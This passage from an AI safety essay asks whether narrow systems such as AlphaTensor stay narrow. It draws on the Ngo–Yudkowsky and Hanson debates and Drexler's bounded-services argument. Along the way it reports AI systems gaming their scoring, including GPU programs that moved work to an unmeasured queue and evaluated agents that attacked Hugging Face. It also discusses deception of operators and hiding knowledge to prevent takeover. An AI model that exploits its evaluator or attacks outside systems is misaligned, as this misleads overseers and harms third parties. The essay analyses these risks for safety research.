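How soon this happened would depend on how hard the message was to find. If sending it took a single button press, an untrained player would probably do it within a few games. If the player had to write 20 characters from an alphabet of 30, there would be about 3.5 × 10^29 possible messages, and random play would practically never find one that changed the score. AlphaTensor's designers faced the same problem with ordinary moves and solved it with millions of practice problems. A language model might not need such practice, because its training text probably includes many examples of network commands.

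Lack of knowledge limits a system, but how much depends on the interface. It matters most when useful actions are rare and nothing in the system's training points to them.

### Whether planning generalizes

Learning to plan in one domain might also improve a system's planning in others. In AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo describes three senses of generality: coping with many environments, learning a new task from a few demonstrations, and acting coherently for days or months. He thinks the three are connected, partly because a system in a narrow domain can memorize heuristics. AlphaTensor wasn't general in any of these senses. It worked on one family of problems, trained on about 1.2 billion examples, and never played a game longer than 125 moves.

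Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a similar case in 2021, an AI trained only to prove mathematical theorems. Ngo thought it could become far better than people at this without any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what theorem proving requires will think it is more separate from other abilities than it is. Humans prove theorems by reusing abilities they developed for things like making stone tools and dealing with other people. He compared it to driving, where a system trained to drive red cars very well would also have at least a basic ability to drive blue ones.

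Yudkowsky allowed, however, that a "shallow mind" might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, by learning many simple patterns through self-play and searching very deeply. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his view of intelligence. He also expected ability to spread to other domains more slowly if a network only recognized patterns and the search was separate, though he warned that this wasn't a general recipe for safety.

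AlphaTensor, published a year later, is close to what Yudkowsky described. It learned patterns partly from its own games, used a separate search and worked in one area of mathematics. It is good evidence that such a system can find new mathematical results without becoming useful elsewhere, but much weaker evidence about a system trained on many subjects, where he expected abilities to carry over.

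His comparison with cars also fits AlphaTensor's search algorithm better than its weights. The algorithm worked on quantum circuits with few changes, so for it the two problems may be like red and blue cars, but the weights needed new training.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that a user can run MuZero with a deeper search, but can't do this with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. He thought the most dangerous systems would probably have a setting that people could turn up in the same way. AlphaTensor's is the number of simulations per move. Increasing it might produce algorithms with fewer multiplications, but every simulated future would still consist of tensors. The same setting could have very different effects in a simulator that included people and computer networks.

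In reply to the general argument, Ngo said the opposite error was also possible, because people who don't know how different human abilities work may lump them together. He gave long-term memory as an example. A system that had only done experiments lasting a few hours might reason well but lose track of its goal after a week. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (pieces of text) and could then handle about 4,000. The three design systems can't settle this disagreement, because their games never ran longer than in training.

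### The human formulation

On one account, the systems could be narrow because people had already done the work that required broad knowledge. Before AlphaTensor began to play, people had recognized that multiplying matrices quickly was the same problem as splitting an array into simple pieces. Playing TensorGame could not lead to that insight, because the game was built on it. People had also chosen the game's moves, allowed coefficients and score.

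In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler made a similar point about AI research. He wrote that automated search and discovery "requires human definition of search spaces", and that defining new ones would depend on human insight "for some time to come". The success of flip graphs fits his view well, since it came from people choosing better moves.

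Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a related disagreement in 2017 over the Go program AlphaGo Zero. They had argued for years about whether AI might suddenly advance very fast, which they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalled that Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge and specialized components to matter more than a system's basic design. But AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and learned without human games. It had a simpler design than earlier versions and became superhuman after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, though he accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI".

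Hanson replied that programmers had long used simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting and linear regression. Most real problems still required complicated combinations of tools, so he thought one more tool was little evidence either way.

AlphaTensor provides some support for both Yudkowsky and Hanson. It beat several human records without copying any known algorithms, but it relied heavily on practice problems that people had designed. They were arguing about the speed of AI progress, though, so neither man was offering a theory of why AlphaGo Zero could play only Go.

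The obvious objection to the formulation account is that defining a problem is itself a task, and a machine might learn to do it. Drexler expected this, arguing that any part of AI research that still needs people is a human task, and that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks. His proposed future includes AI services that develop other services.

AlphaEvolve has already taken over part of this work by rewriting the numerical method used to search for matrix algorithms, but people still supplied the problem, a starting program and an evaluator.

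Suppose a language model also chose the problem, invented the moves, wrote the evaluator and started a search like AlphaTensor's. The combined system would be broader, though the search within it would be as narrow as before. This would show that people aren't essential for formulating the problem. It would also support the idea that formulation needs broader abilities than the search does, since the language model would be supplying them.

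The system would also need a way to tell whether its formulation was right. An evaluator that tested sorting programs only on lists of 0s and 1s, for example, would give some faulty programs a perfect score. To notice the mistake, the language model would have to know what people use sorting programs for, or at least test the programs on other lists.

### The objective

All three games end after a limited number of moves, with a score for the finished object. In the formula for J, the sum stops at T, so a move's value doesn't include any benefit to later games.

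MuZero's work on video compression shows how much this can matter. Its score compared each attempt with the average of its earlier attempts at the same video. Suppose a player makes ten attempts, all within the size limit, with picture quality rated from 1 to 10. A player trying to win only the current attempt will aim for 10 every time, so after the first attempt it can only tie with its own average. A player trying to win as many attempts as possible could start at 1 and improve by one point each time, beating its average nine times. The actions, observations and scoring rule are the same for both players, but only the second has a reason to do badly on purpose. MuZero's training counted each attempt separately, so it didn't reward this strategy.

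Drexler uses the same idea to argue that very capable AI could be safe. He describes AI systems as services that do bounded jobs with limited resources and then stop. Other writers had worried that almost any goal would give an intelligent system reasons to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with most goals. Drexler replies that such reasons come mainly from goals about the indefinite future, so a system whose job ends soon need not have them, however intelligent it is.

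Drexler's main example is translation, a task that ends once one text has been turned into another. A good translator might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry. He argues that training for both quality and efficiency would focus this knowledge on the translation, because using it for anything else would waste computing power.

However, a time limit doesn't restrict what a system does before it expires. The GPU programs that moved their work to an unmeasured queue were each meant to score well on one short task. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking part in an evaluation. If cheating raises the score before the end, a bounded objective can reward it as much as an open-ended one. Short episodes mainly remove the reasons for long-term plans, such as gaining resources that would be useful only years later.

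Drexler doesn't claim that bounded tasks remove every risk. He lists as an open question how evolutionary pressures might produce harmful strategies in systems that don't look like agents, and he expects people to want some AI systems that plan and act in the world.

### What different safety claims need

A system may be unable to act outside its domain, or it may have nothing in its weights, simulator or observations that represents anything outside that domain. Either can be true without the other. A language model that can only answer "yes" or "no" may represent a great deal about the world but can do very little directly. Conversely, nothing in Layzell's evolutionary search represented radio waves, but its circuits used them.

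Safety arguments that treat these as the same can fail when somebody changes the system. The table shows what several common claims depend on.

| Claim | What would support it | What could make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system can't send data over a network | None of its actions can cause this | An overlooked connection in the software or hardware |
| It won't plan to deceive its operators | It has no representation of them, or gains nothing by deceiving them | Training on information about people, combined with a reward for misleading them |
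| It won't exploit its evaluator | Its output can't change how the evaluator works or what it measures | Running the evaluator in the same process as the program it tests |
| It will stay narrow if somebody gives it new tools | It knows nothing useful about the tools and can't learn about them | Further training with the tools |
| Its results are safe to use | Independent checks of the results | Tests that miss important cases |

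The second claim is about planning. A program that learns from human ratings might still mislead people without representing them, if misleading answers happened to get better ratings. The third claim can fail in the same way, as Thompson's and Layzell's circuits showed.

Some safety proposals depend on keeping knowledge out of a system. A reader's comment reproduced on the forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* suggests using a narrow AI for safety research and hiding so many facts about physics and human biology from it that it couldn't model the world well enough to take over. This could work even if the AI had a fairly wide interface, but only if it couldn't infer the missing facts. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky raised a similar problem with limiting how much of the past a system can see. The system can still get information about earlier events from anything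 it sees that depends on them.

Drexler's translator, by contrast, may know almost everything, so its safety has to come from its objective and from limits on its resources and time. AlphaTensor can't show whether those would be enough, because it had a bounded objective but also had no representation of people and no way to affect anything except a tensor. A better test would use a system with broad knowledge and many possible actions, and vary only whether its reward continues after the task ends.
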